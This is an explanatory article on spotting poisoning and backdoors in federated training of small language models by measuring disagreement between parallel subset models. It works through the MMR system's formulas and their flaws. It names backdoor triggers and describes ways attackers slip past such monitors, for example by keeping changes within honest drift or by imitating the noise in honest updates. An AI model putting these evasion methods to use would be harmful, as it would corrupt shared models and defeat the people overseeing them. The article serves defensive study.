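# Using disagreement between parallel models to find malicious contributors in distributed learning

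## What is being compared, and why might it expose an attacker?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that hold them. Clients may be phones, sensors or organisations, and a central server coordinates them. Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) divides each round of training into three steps. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains that model further on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between its trained model and the one it received. The server then combines the updates, usually by taking an average that gives more weight to clients with more data, and applies the result to the model. The server never sees the data behind an update, which protects the clients'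 privacy but also makes a dishonest client harder to detect.

An attacker can take over genuine clients or enrol fake ones. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, give the example of one powerful computer that simulates many smartphones. Using such clients to harm the trained model is called poisoning. A malicious client can corrupt its training data and then train as instructed, or it can write any numbers directly into its update. The second method is at least as powerful, because it can reproduce the effect of any corrupted dataset.

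Some poisoning makes the model worse in general, but a backdoor changes its behaviour only on inputs that contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the standard example, malicious clients relabel cars with certain stripes as birds and scale up their updates. The finished model then classifies those cars as birds and everything else normally. Malicious clients may also coordinate, and *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) assumes that they can adjust their updates after training to get past the server's defences.

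The obvious defence is to inspect the clients one at a time. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), for instance, the server generates a synthetic dataset, runs each client's model on it, and looks for models whose loss (a measure of error) is high compared with the median. This works best when honest clients resemble each other, but they often don't, because their data come from different distributions (such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID). In *Exploration and Exploitation in Federated Learning to Exclude Clients with Poisoned Data*, Tabatabai, Mohammed and colleagues (2022) gave each simulated client handwritten characters from only two of 62 classes. Honest clients with such uneven data can send very different updates. Tabatabai and colleagues warn that defences against poisoning can discriminate against minorities whose data differ for legitimate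 reasons. For a similar reason, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends checking the false-positive rate of such screening within benign subgroups.

Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of a group's updates, can prevent it from inspecting individual updates. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clients whose updates are $x_a$ and $x_b$. The clients agree on a random number $s$, then one sends $x_a + s$ and the other sends $x_b - s$. Each message alone looks like noise, but $s$ cancels when the server adds them. The protocol also hides attackers' updates, and in a test in the paper, a single attacker was enough to plant a backdoor. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) treats ordinary federated learning as the case where every group has one member, and full secure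 aggregation as the case where one group contains everyone. With groups of intermediate size, the server sees several totals and can compare them.

### Three models, one attacker

A server can extend the comparison of groups by training several models in parallel, each on updates from a different subset of the clients. Each of these is a subset model, and together they form an ensemble. If the clients are broadly similar and the server draws the subsets at random, the models should be broadly similar too. A subset that includes a malicious client is contaminated, and its model gets a push that the others don't. The server looks for that push by measuring divergence, which is how far two subset models differ in their parameters, losses or predictions. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) bases its system, Multi-Model Rotation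 (MMR), on this idea.

In an invented example with nine clients, the model is a single number that starts at zero, and honest clients send updates near 1. Client 5, in the subset that trains model B, is malicious and sends 4.

| Subset model | Clients | Their updates | Model after averaging | Mean distance to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 1.0, 4.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
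| C | 7, 8, 9 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.50 |

Suppose first that the server trains one model on all nine clients. The result is about 1.37, whereas the eight honest clients alone would have produced 1.04. The server has no reason to suspect 1.37, because it has no second model to compare it with.

Suppose the server has only A and B. They are 1.0 apart, so something may be wrong, but the distance is the same measured from either model and can't show which one is at fault. Comparing each model with their average doesn't help either, since both are exactly 0.5 from it. The server needs other evidence, such as results on a probe set, a small collection of inputs that it holds and runs through both models. If B does badly on the probe set, B is the suspect. A well-made backdoor may not show up in this test, because it changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that contain the trigger.

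With model C added, A and C are 0.1 apart and B is far from both, so B stands out on distance alone. Singling out one model by distance therefore requires at least three models.

The same count appears in an older problem, where a master computer sends calculations to workers that may be faulty. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019), the master gives the same data point to several workers. If at most $f$ workers are faulty, $f+1$ copies of the answer are enough to detect a fault, and $2f+1$ are enough to identify who caused it by majority vote. With one faulty worker, detection therefore takes two copies and identification takes three.

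But their workers all compute on the same data, so honest answers match exactly and any mismatch proves a fault. Federated clients have private data, so honest subset models always differ a little, as A and C do, and the server has to judge how much difference is too much. The server also can't tell from the table whether client 5 is an attacker or an honest client with very unusual data, because either could send 4.0 and produce the same entries.

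The reasoning also holds only if most of the subsets are clean. If a second attacker among C's clients moves C to 2.1, then A, the only clean model, has the largest mean distance. If attackers push all three models equally, the divergence disappears. The chance that a subset contains an attacker depends heavily on its size. When 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious, a random subset of 10 is contaminated with probability $1-\binom{980}{10}/\binom{1000}{10}$, or about 18%. For a subset of 50, the probability is about 65%, and a typical trio of models would no longer have a clean majority.

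Behfar and Mortier tested ensembles of different sizes in a simulation with 100 clients, five of them malicious, and about a fifth of the clients present in any round. With one model, the detector stayed inactive under all three attacks. With two, the models visibly diverged, but in the backdoor runs the system raised repeated alerts without isolating either model. With three, the system could single out the bad model, but not reliably. It quarantined models only under a slow-drift attack, and in only one run out of three.

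Comparing models can be less sensitive than comparing the clients' updates directly. Client 5's update is 3 above a typical honest one, but model B is only about 1 above its neighbours because averaging dilutes the attack. A server that can read all nine updates would therefore spot client 5 at once. Under secure aggregation, the server may have only group totals, but MMR's server receives each client's update. Behfar and Mortier argue for comparing models because defences that follow a client's updates over time need to see that client repeatedly, and devices at the edge of a network come and go. A client present in a fifth of rounds appears only about four times in twenty, whereas the server can compare the models in any round. They add that coordinated attackers can shift the average without any single update looking extreme, which is a reason to watch the models as well as the updates.

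### Three decisions

Once model B has stood out, the server still has to decide whether B is abnormal or has merely drifted within the normal range. It also has to identify which client is responsible, a step called attribution, and choose a response, such as restoring an earlier version of B, giving some clients less weight, or shutting them out.

Each decision can go wrong independently. In the example, the alarm about B is correct, but a server that expelled all three of B's clients would remove two honest ones along with the attacker. Behfar and Mortier's design has a separate component for each job: a divergence monitor, an attribution stage and an anomaly handler. A good score for the monitor therefore doesn't show that the system blames the right clients.

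Many defences, including a line of work described in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022), filter corrupted results out of training without trying to find out who sent them. Tabatabai and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They train several clusters of clients in parallel, delete the cluster whose predictions agree least with the average of all the clusters, and move its clients into the cluster that agrees most. This step expels no one. A separate test compares each client's predictions with those of its own cluster's model and expels a fixed quota of the lowest scorers. If the quota is 10%, the lowest-scoring tenth of each cluster is expelled, whether or not any of those clients has poisoned anything.

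### Outvoting and raising an alarm

The same ensemble can also be used to outvote malicious clients without identifying them. In 2021, Cao, Jia and Gong proposed training many models on random subsets of clients and returning the most common prediction, so that the other models outvote a contaminated one. They proved that a limited number of malicious clients cannot change the result. *BRFID* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, uses a simple version of this method. Three clients contribute 100 decision trees each, and when one client is malicious, the 200 honest trees outvote its 100 bad ones.

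Voting overrules models that disagree with the majority, while an alarm treats their disagreement as a possible sign of an attack. This raises the stakes for honest clients with unusual data. If their model sets off the alarm, they may come under suspicion, whereas in a vote they would only lose influence over the answer.

Using such disagreement to find corrupted data is older than federated learning. In *Casting out demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) worked on sensors that learn a model of normal network traffic and flag departures from it. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat it as normal. To prevent this, they cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a "micro-model" on each. The micro-models then voted on every packet in a further stretch of traffic, and any packet that too many of them flagged as abnormal was left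 out of the final training set. An attack usually falls within a few slices, so most micro-models are trained without it and flag it as abnormal. For a sensor called Anagram, the detection rate rose from 0% to 100% on all three monitored hosts, with false positives at or below about a third of a percent.

Cretu and colleagues then planted one attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final model. Detection of attacks fell to between 29% and 38%, because no micro-model was left that flagged the packet as abnormal. They proposed that different sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic, in the hope that an attacker couldn't saturate all of them at once. The method only discards packets, so it didn't need to attribute them to anyone.

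Federated learning also had this kind of alarm before MMR. Zhang and colleagues put clients into random subgroups for one round and measured how far each subgroup's combined model was from the current global model. When these distances were more spread out than in recent rounds, the server replaced the farthest subgroup's contribution with the global model and checked again. In simulations with 1,000 clients in 27 subgroups, the method detected backdoor attacks late in training every time in most scenarios, with no false positives. When attackers outnumbered subgroups, training stalled because the server discarded most of what it received. *Precision Guided Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) likewise splits clients into zones and aggregates each zone separately.

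Behfar and Mortier's MMR keeps several small language models from round to round, whereas the subgroups in *SAFELearning* last for one round and feed one global model. An attacker's influence that is too weak to notice at first therefore has time to build up. However, MMR draws new subsets of clients in every round, so over a long enough run the same attacker can end up contributing to every model. Behfar and Mortier tested the system only in simulation, on one workstation with up to 100 clients, and leave thorough testing against attackers who know about the detector to future work.

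## How is disagreement between models measured?

Behfar and Mortier describe MMR as a loop that runs on the server. Before training starts, the server makes several identical copies of one small language model, such as DistilGPT-2, and saves a clean copy to fall back on. In each round it then works through these steps:

1. It draws a random subset of clients for each model. The subsets may overlap.
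2. It sends each subset the current version of its model and collects the clients' updates.
3. It combines the updates separately for each model.
4. At set intervals, it merges all the models into one and saves the result as a checkpoint.
5. At other set intervals, it compares the models with each other and runs each one on the probe set.
6. If a result crosses a threshold, it flags the model, looks for the clients responsible and responds, for instance by restoring a checkpoint.

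Two details of this loop can weaken the comparison. A malicious client that belongs to two subsets can push both models the same way, which leaves them closer together than if it had joined only one. The server also saves the checkpoint before it compares the models, so a checkpoint can already contain an attack by the time the server detects it.

### Distance between parameters

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, $\theta$. The length of that list as a vector, $\|\theta\|$, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For models $i$ and $j$, MMR's parameter divergence is

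$$D^{(\theta)}_{ij} = \frac{\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\theta_i\|^2 + \|\theta_j\|^2\right)}$$

The top is the squared distance between the models, and the bottom is their average squared length.

In an invented example, three models have two parameters each and all start at (2, 2). After one round, A is at (3, 4), B is at (5, 0) and C is at (4, 3), so each has a squared length of 25. The squared distance between A and B is $(3-5)^2 + (4-0)^2 = 20$, so their divergence is 20/25, or 0.8. The divergence is 0.08 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C.

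This measure is at most 4. For any two vectors, $\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2 + \|\theta_i + \theta_j\|^2 = 2\|\theta_i\|^2 + 2\|\theta_j\|^2$. Since $\|\theta_i + \theta_j\|^2$ can't be negative, the squared distance is at most $2\|\theta_i\|^2 + 2\|\theta_j\|^2$, which is four times the denominator. The divergence reaches 4 only if one model is the exact negative of the other. If an attacker makes one model's parameters far larger than the other's, the divergence approaches 2.

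However, Behfar and Mortier report divergences as high as 99 in their experiments, and their printed formula can't produce those numbers. They may be distances without the formula's division step, but the paper doesn't explain them, so readers can't use them to choose a threshold for that formula.

The division also makes the measure very small for a model that has already had a lot of training. Suppose the starting model has length 100 and each copy moves a distance of 1 during fine-tuning. The copies are at most 2 apart, so their divergence is at most about 0.0004. A server can avoid this by subtracting the starting parameters from each copy before applying the formula. In the earlier example, that raises the divergence between A and B from 0.8 to 2.2.

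### Difference in losses

MMR's other formula compares how the models behave on the probe set $V$. For each input $x$, the server takes the difference between the two models' losses, ignores its sign, and averages over all inputs:

$$D^{(L)}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{x \in V} |L_i(x) - L_j(x)|$$

Suppose the three models have these losses on four probe inputs:

| Probe input | Model A | Model B | Model C |
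|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The loss divergence is 0.30 between A and B, 0.25 between B and C, and 0.05 between A and C, so B stands out even though all three models have the same average loss. The equal averages matter because Behfar and Mortier's description of the algorithm doesn't quite match their formula. In the description, the server computes only one average loss per model, so it would find no difference between A, B and C.

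To get one score per model, the server takes a weighted mean of the two divergences and averages it over all the other models. With $N_m$ models, the score is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N_m - 1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[\alpha D^{(\theta)}_{ij} + (1-\alpha) D^{(L)}_{ij}\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Behfar and Mortier don't give the value they used. With $\alpha = 0.5$, B scores 0.44, A scores 0.31 and C scores 0.20.

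Model A's score is fairly high because its distance from B counts towards both models' scores. With three models, the highest score can therefore be at most twice the second highest, however extreme the outlier is. With five models the limit is four times, so a larger ensemble can make a single bad model stand out more clearly.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 doesn't necessarily give the two parts equal influence. In the fine-tuning example, the parameter part was at most 0.0004, so even a loss difference of 0.05 would far outweigh it. The algorithm avoids this problem by setting separate thresholds for parameters and losses, but it then doesn't use the combined score.

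### Angle between updates

The server can also compare the directions in which the models moved during the round. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for two updates $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Behfar and Mortier list gradient similarity as a possible signal but give no formula for it.

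In the example, the combined updates are (1, 2) for A, (3, −2) for B and (2, 1) for C. The cosine is 0.80 between A and C, 0.50 between B and C, and −0.12 between A and B. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers machines training one model together with no attackers, averages the cosine over all pairs. Here that average is 0.39. The average can show that there is a problem but not which model is causing it. According to the paper, the average can fall while the machines' losses stay similar, so it can add information that the losses don't provide.

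Honest clients' updates often point in quite different directions. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) measured the cosines between honest clients' updates under two training methods. In FedSGD, where each client sends a single gradient, the cosines varied widely and many were negative, even when the clients' data came from the same distribution. In FedAvg, where clients train for longer before reporting, the updates pointed in almost the same direction when the clients' data were similar, and less so when the data were heterogeneous.

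Comparing subset models should be steadier than comparing single clients, because averaging updates reduces the noise. If each honest update is a shared direction plus independent noise, and any two have a cosine of 0.1, then two averages of 10 updates would have a cosine of about 0.53, and two averages of 50 would have about 0.85. But averaging also dilutes the attack.

The angle between updates becomes less useful near the end of training. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) found that the cosines between honest updates dropped sharply towards zero after several rounds, even though the clients had similar data and the distances between their updates were shrinking. By then the model has little left to learn, so the updates share less of a common direction and are mostly noise. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that an attacker who imitates this noise can't be distinguished from honest clients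 by angle. About half of all updates, honest or malicious, would then have a negative cosine with the average.

### Disagreement between predictions

The simplest comparison of behaviour is the share of inputs on which two models predict different labels. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, used it to study how much independently trained models differ:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[f(x_n;\theta_i) \neq f(x_n;\theta_j)\right]$$

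Here $f$ is the predicted label, and the bracket counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose each probe input in the example has two possible labels, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. A loss above about 0.69 means the model chose the wrong label. Only B's loss of 0.8 on the first input is that high, so B disagrees with each of the others on 25% of inputs, while A and C never disagree. The exact sizes of B's losses on the other three inputs don't affect the result, because they reflect only how confident B is in the correct label.

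Less accurate models can disagree more, because they can be wrong in different ways. To adjust for this, Fort and colleagues divide the disagreement by the error rate. A server that already takes a majority vote among its subset models, as in the system of Cao and colleagues, can measure disagreement from the same predictions with almost no extra computation.

### What each measure needs and what it can miss

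| Measure | What the server must hold | Main cost of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter distance | Every subset model | One pass through the parameters per pair of models |
| Update angle | Each model's combined update | One pass through the parameters per pair of models |
| Loss difference | Every subset model and probe inputs with correct answers | Running every model on every probe input |
| Prediction disagreement | Every subset model and probe inputs, without answers | Running every model on every probe input |

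For language models, the difference between the last two rows is small, because the next word in ordinary text serves as the correct answer. Five models of 80 million parameters each form ten pairs, so measuring all the distances means comparing 800 million pairs of numbers. A probe set of 1,000 inputs would require 5,000 model runs.

The resources needed for these comparisons depend on the number of models, not the number of clients. The server can make all of the comparisons using group totals, such as those available to the server in the system of Xhemrishi and colleagues, without access to individual updates.

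A backdoor is the hardest case for the two measures that use a probe set, because they can detect it only if the probe set contains the trigger. One trigger in Behfar and Mortier's experiments was the phrase "The secret code is 1234 and". A probe set is unlikely to contain that phrase by chance, so a contaminated model could have normal losses and predictions on every probe input, and adding more ordinary inputs wouldn't help much.

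Parameter distance may still reveal the backdoor, because the attacker has to change some parameters to plant it. But distance treats all parameters alike, and a small change to certain parameters can do more harm than a large change elsewhere. An attacker who keeps the change within the normal spread of honest models will avoid detection.

The angle between updates has a different weakness, because it ignores their size. If an attacker multiplies A's update by ten, from (1, 2) to (10, 20), its cosine with every other update stays the same, though parameter distance would easily reveal the change.

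Comparing each update with the overall average can identify the wrong client as faulty. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019) explains that a faulty client with very large values pulls the average towards itself, so its cosine similarity with the average is close to 1, while the honest clients' similarities are lower. Comparing models in pairs avoids this problem.

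Prediction disagreement can miss an attack that gradually makes a model less confident without changing its top prediction. The loss difference would detect this attack sooner. Because the measures miss different attacks, combining parameter distance with a measure of behaviour helps a server more than using two measures of behaviour.

### Why honest models drift apart

Subset models diverge even without an attacker, most obviously because they learn from different clients. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, trained models across ten honest clients and compared each with a model trained centrally from the same starting point. They measured the distance between the two models' weights, divided by the length of the central model's weight vector. This distance grew as the clients' data became more uneven, from a random mix of ten classes to two classes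 per client and then to one. The effect was strongest in the first convolutional layer and the last layer, so the normal range of disagreement may differ across parts of a network.

Training on random subsets of broadly similar data is enough to cause drift. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, split a dataset in half and trained one copy of the same network on each half. They then measured how much the loss rose along a straight line between the two copies' parameters, a rise called the loss barrier. A high barrier means the copies have settled on distinct solutions. With small batches of data, they found barriers for every type of network except the simplest. Larger batches and smaller learning rates made the copies more similar.

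Small random differences in training can also make models diverge, such as the order in which they process the data or how hardware rounds numbers. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all such randomness and trained two identical copies of an image classifier, making one small change to one copy's parameters. Changing a single parameter at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same change had much less effect after the first 0.5% of training.

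Models that start from a pre-trained network, as MMR's do, are usually far more stable. However, Kwok and colleagues found that more pre-training made some language models less stable during fine-tuning.

Finally, models with different parameters can behave identically. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by $b$ gives the same outputs with $(a, b) = (1, 4)$ as with $(4, 1)$. But the squared distance between these settings is 18 and their average squared length is 17, so MMR's formula gives a divergence of 1.06, higher than the divergence between A and B.

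It's unclear how much this matters for models that start out identical. Networks can also represent the same function with their neurons in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues tried to realign the neurons of copies that had drifted apart. This didn't lower the loss barriers, which suggests the copies had learned different functions.

Parameter distance is an unreliable measure of how differently two models behave. Hepburn and colleagues found simple networks with almost no loss barrier between them although their parameters were nearly at right angles, and deep networks with a loss barrier although their parameters were very similar. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and loss barriers rose together in image classifiers but had little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. This is a problem for MMR, which fine-tunes language models and uses parameter distance as one of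 its two signals.

The normal amount of disagreement also depends on how training is set up. In *DiLoCo* (2023), copies of a language model train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange updates. A later version, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), found that the copies' updates were less similar in larger models. *MT-DAO* (2025) uses an optimiser that carries over much of the direction of earlier updates, and it kept the cosine between each machine's update and the average update above 0.95. A cosine of 0.7 might therefore be alarming in one system and normal in another, so a server has to estimate the normal range from its own training runs.

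### Total distance and the change in one round

MMR's parameter divergence measures the distance between the models' current parameters, so it includes everything that has separated them since training started. Zhao and colleagues split this kind of distance into a part left over from earlier rounds and a part added in the latest round. A detector can produce very different results for the same attack depending on which part it uses.

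An attack can be easier to detect from the distance between two models' latest updates than from the distance between the models themselves. Suppose honest variation adds about 1 to the squared distance between the models in each round, always in a new random direction. After 100 rounds, the squared distance is about 100. If an attacker adds another 10 in the next round, the total rises to about 111, which may look like ordinary variation. The squared distance between that round's updates, however, is about 11 instead of the usual 1, which makes the attack obvious.

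A slow attack, by contrast, is easier to detect from the distance between the models themselves than from the distance between their latest updates. If an attacker pushes one model by 0.3 in the same direction every round, this adds only 0.09 to the squared distance between the latest updates, which is easy to miss. After 100 rounds, however, the pushes add up to 30, which adds 900 to the squared distance between the models, making it about 1,000 instead of 100. In MMR this build-up would usually be slower, because the attacker's pushes end up spread over several models.

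A server should therefore record both the total distance between the models and the distance between their latest updates. The change in total distance can't fully replace the second measurement, because if an attacker pushes model B towards model A, the total distance falls even though the two updates were very different.

Comparing models less often makes a brief attack harder to detect. If the server compares them only every tenth round, each comparison includes ten rounds of honest drift. Restoring a model from a checkpoint also changes its distance from the others abruptly, so the server has to start a new record for that model or it may mistake the restoration for an attack.

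## How much disagreement does poisoning add?

Honest subset models drift apart even without an attack, so divergence can reveal an attacker only if poisoning adds noticeably to that drift. Behfar and Mortier's Theorem 1 gives the average amount poisoning adds in one round of training, taken over all the ways the server might draw its clients.

The theorem concerns two models that start the round with the same parameters. For each model, the server draws $n$ clients at random and averages their updates. A share $p$ of all clients is malicious. An honest client sends $g + \xi_h$, where $g$ is the average honest update and $\xi_h$ is the client's own deviation from it. A malicious client sends $g + b + \xi_m$, where $b$ is a fixed bias shared by all malicious clients and $\xi_m$ is a deviation that varies from client to client. Both deviations average to zero.

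$\Sigma_h$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the covariance matrices of the honest and malicious deviations. They describe how much each parameter varies and how the parameters vary together. The formula uses only their traces, $\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$ and $\text{tr}(\Sigma_m)$. Each trace is the sum of the variances of all the parameters, which equals the average squared length of a deviation. Honest clients with unusual data make $\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$ larger. The step size $\eta$ is the factor by which the server multiplies the average update before adding it to the model.

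With these symbols, the expected squared distance between the two models after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|^2 = \frac{2\eta^2}{n}\left[p(1-p)\|b\|^2 + p\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_m) + (1-p)\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)\right]$$

### Deriving the formula

The proof starts with one client drawn at random. Its average update is $g + pb$, because the bias is present with probability $p$. Honest updates are centred at a distance of $p\|b\|$ from this average, and malicious updates at a distance of $(1-p)\|b\|$ on the other side. Weighting the squared distances by how common each kind of client is gives the variance that the bias creates:

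$$(1-p)\,p^2\|b\|^2 + p\,(1-p)^2\|b\|^2 = p(1-p)\|b\|^2$$

Suppose updates are single numbers, honest ones average 1, malicious ones average 4, and 5% of clients are malicious. The overall average is 1.15, so the honest average is 0.15 below it and the malicious average is 2.85 above it. The average of the squared distances, weighted by each group's share of clients, is $0.95 \times 0.0225 + 0.05 \times 8.1225 = 0.4275$. The formula gives the same result, since $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 3^2 = 0.4275$.

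The clients' deviations add their own variance, again weighted by how common each kind of client is. This completes the expression in square brackets, the total variance of one random client's update.

The remaining factors come from averaging the updates, comparing the two averages, and scaling by the step size. Averaging $n$ independent updates divides the variance by $n$. The two averages are independent and have the same mean, so the expected squared distance between them is twice the variance of either one. The step size $\eta$ multiplies the squared distance by $\eta^2$.

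*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) derives the same split for any dataset in which a fraction of the points are corrupted, not just for federated learning. Their version keeps the whole covariance matrix, and taking its trace gives the expression in the brackets.

### The size of the increase

Without attackers, $p$ is zero and the expected squared distance is $2\eta^2\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)/n$. Dividing the theorem's formula by this honest baseline gives the relative size of the divergence under poisoning:

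$$1 + p(1-p)\frac{\|b\|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)} + p\left(\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_m)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose 5% of clients are malicious and their updates vary as much as honest ones, so the last term is zero. If the bias is about as long as a typical honest deviation, $\|b\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$ and the increase is $0.05 \times 0.95$, or 4.75%. If $\|b\|^2$ is ten times larger, the increase is 47.5%. These percentages and those below are calculated from the formula, not measured in experiments. MMR's measure also divides the squared distance by the models' average squared length, but this changes the honest and poisoned figures by nearly the same factor.

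A 4.75% increase in disagreement is small, and a 47.5% increase requires conspicuously long malicious updates. If the shared part $g$ is short compared with the deviations, a malicious update is about 1.4 times as long as an honest one in the first case and about 3.3 times as long in the second.

There is some evidence that $g$ can be that short. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the length of the average update with between a few dozen and several hundred clients per round. On a Stack Overflow dataset, FedAvg clients sent updates that were almost at right angles to each other. The squared length of their average was roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients, which is what averaging produces when independent deviations dominate, and it fits the theorem's honest baseline of $1/n$. With FedSGD, the length fell only slightly as the number of clients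 grew, so the ratio between $g$ and the deviations depends on the training method.

The increase also depends on the attackers' share, but it doesn't always grow with the harm they do. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the clients are malicious and falls after that. It is the same at 95% as at 5%, although the average shift in the models, $pb$, is 19 times larger at 95%. If every client is malicious, the bias adds nothing to the divergence.

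### Do smaller subsets make detection easier?

Behfar and Mortier conclude from the $1/n$ in the formula that smaller subsets make detection easier, all else being equal. The absolute increase does grow as subsets shrink. If $\eta$, $\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$ and $\|b\|^2$ are all 1 and $p$ is 0.05, poisoning adds 0.0019 to the expected squared distance with 50 clients per model and about 0.024 with 4.

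But the honest baseline grows too, from 0.04 to 0.5. Poisoning increases divergence by 4.75% in both cases, because $n$ cancels when the poisoned figure is divided by the honest one. A server has to judge divergence against normal drift, so a larger absolute increase doesn't help if normal drift has grown by the same factor.

The average hides a difference between large and small subsets, though. Suppose the two subsets contain $m_1$ and $m_2$ attackers. The bias then moves the models apart by $(m_1 - m_2)\,b/n$, before the step size, and adds

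$$\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{n}\right)^2\|b\|^2$$

to the squared distance. Only the difference in the number of attackers matters. If each subset has two, the bias shifts both models equally and cancels from the comparison.

With 20 clients per model and 5% malicious, the possible differences have these probabilities and effects:

| Difference in number of attackers | Share of pairs | Increase if $\lVert b\rVert^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$ | Increase if $\lVert b\rVert^2 = 10\,\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$ |
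|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 5% | 22.5% | 225% |
| 4 or more | 1% | 40% or more | 400% or more |

The average increases are still 4.75% and 47.5%, but about three quarters of pairs are well below them. In the 31% of pairs with no difference, the bias adds nothing. Both subsets are clean in only 13% of pairs. In the 18% that make up the rest of this group, both models are contaminated to the same degree, so their divergence looks normal.

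Smaller subsets change how often the bias appears in the comparison and how strongly. The chance that a subset is clean is $(1-p)^n$, since each of its $n$ clients has to be honest. The table assumes 5% malicious clients and, for the last column, a bias with $\|b\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$:

| Clients per subset | Chance that a subset is clean | Chance that exactly one of three subsets is contaminated | Increase when one subset has one attacker and the other has none |
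|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 37% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 2% | 1% |

With 4 clients per model, most pairs of models contain no attackers, but a lone attacker adds five times as much disagreement, relative to normal drift, as with 20. With 50 clients, nearly every model contains an attacker and the models differ only slightly. The case for small subsets is that they leave clean models for comparison and dilute each attacker less. It does not depend on the $1/n$ in the theorem.

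Subsets can also be too small for a comparison of three models. A bad model is easiest to single out when exactly one of the three is contaminated, and the chance of this peaks at 44% with about 8 clients per subset. The best size depends on $p$, which the server usually doesn't know.

The expression $(1-p)^n$ treats every draw as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. Cao and colleagues give the exact formula for subsets without repeats. With five malicious clients in a pool of 100, the exact chance of a clean subset is still 81% for 4 clients but falls to 32% for 20 and 3% for 50. The approximation overestimates this chance when the subset is a large part of the pool.

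Some rounds contain no signal because malicious clients participate intermittently. In Behfar and Mortier's setup with five malicious clients, each is available in a fifth of rounds, so all five are absent from about a third of rounds ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

### What the second model contributes

For a single round, the theorem doesn't establish its intended conclusion, that comparing models reveals poisoning even when each model looks normal alone. The quantity in the brackets is the variance of one client's update, and a server that receives individual updates, as MMR's does, can estimate it from the clients of one model. The server can do this even when clients participate intermittently, because it doesn't need to have seen them before.

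The direct estimate would also be more precise, because three models with 20 clients each give the server 60 updates, and comparing the models reduces those to three averages. Comparing averages becomes much more useful if secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Even then, the server could compare totals from several groups that all train one model, as Zhang and colleagues do in *SAFELearning*.

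Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, use the squared distance between two averages to test whether two populations have different means, for example in the activity of a set of genes. They first remove the terms that come from each sample's squared length, because those terms don't help compare the means. In MMR, both subsets come from one pool of clients, so their average updates have the same expected value as each other, with or without attackers. Chen and Qin's corrected statistic would therefore average zero in both situations, because the increase in Theorem 1 comes entirely from the terms they remove.

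MMR's divergence increases with extra variance but does not capture the shift that poisoning causes in every model. That shift averages $pb$ however many clients each model has. With 5% malicious clients and $\|b\|^2 = \text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$, its squared length is 0.25% of $\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$, again leaving out the step size. Larger subsets therefore make the poisoning harder to detect but no less harmful, as the bias's contribution to the squared distance falls from about 2.4% of $\text{tr}(\Sigma_h)$ with 4 clients to 0.19% with 50.

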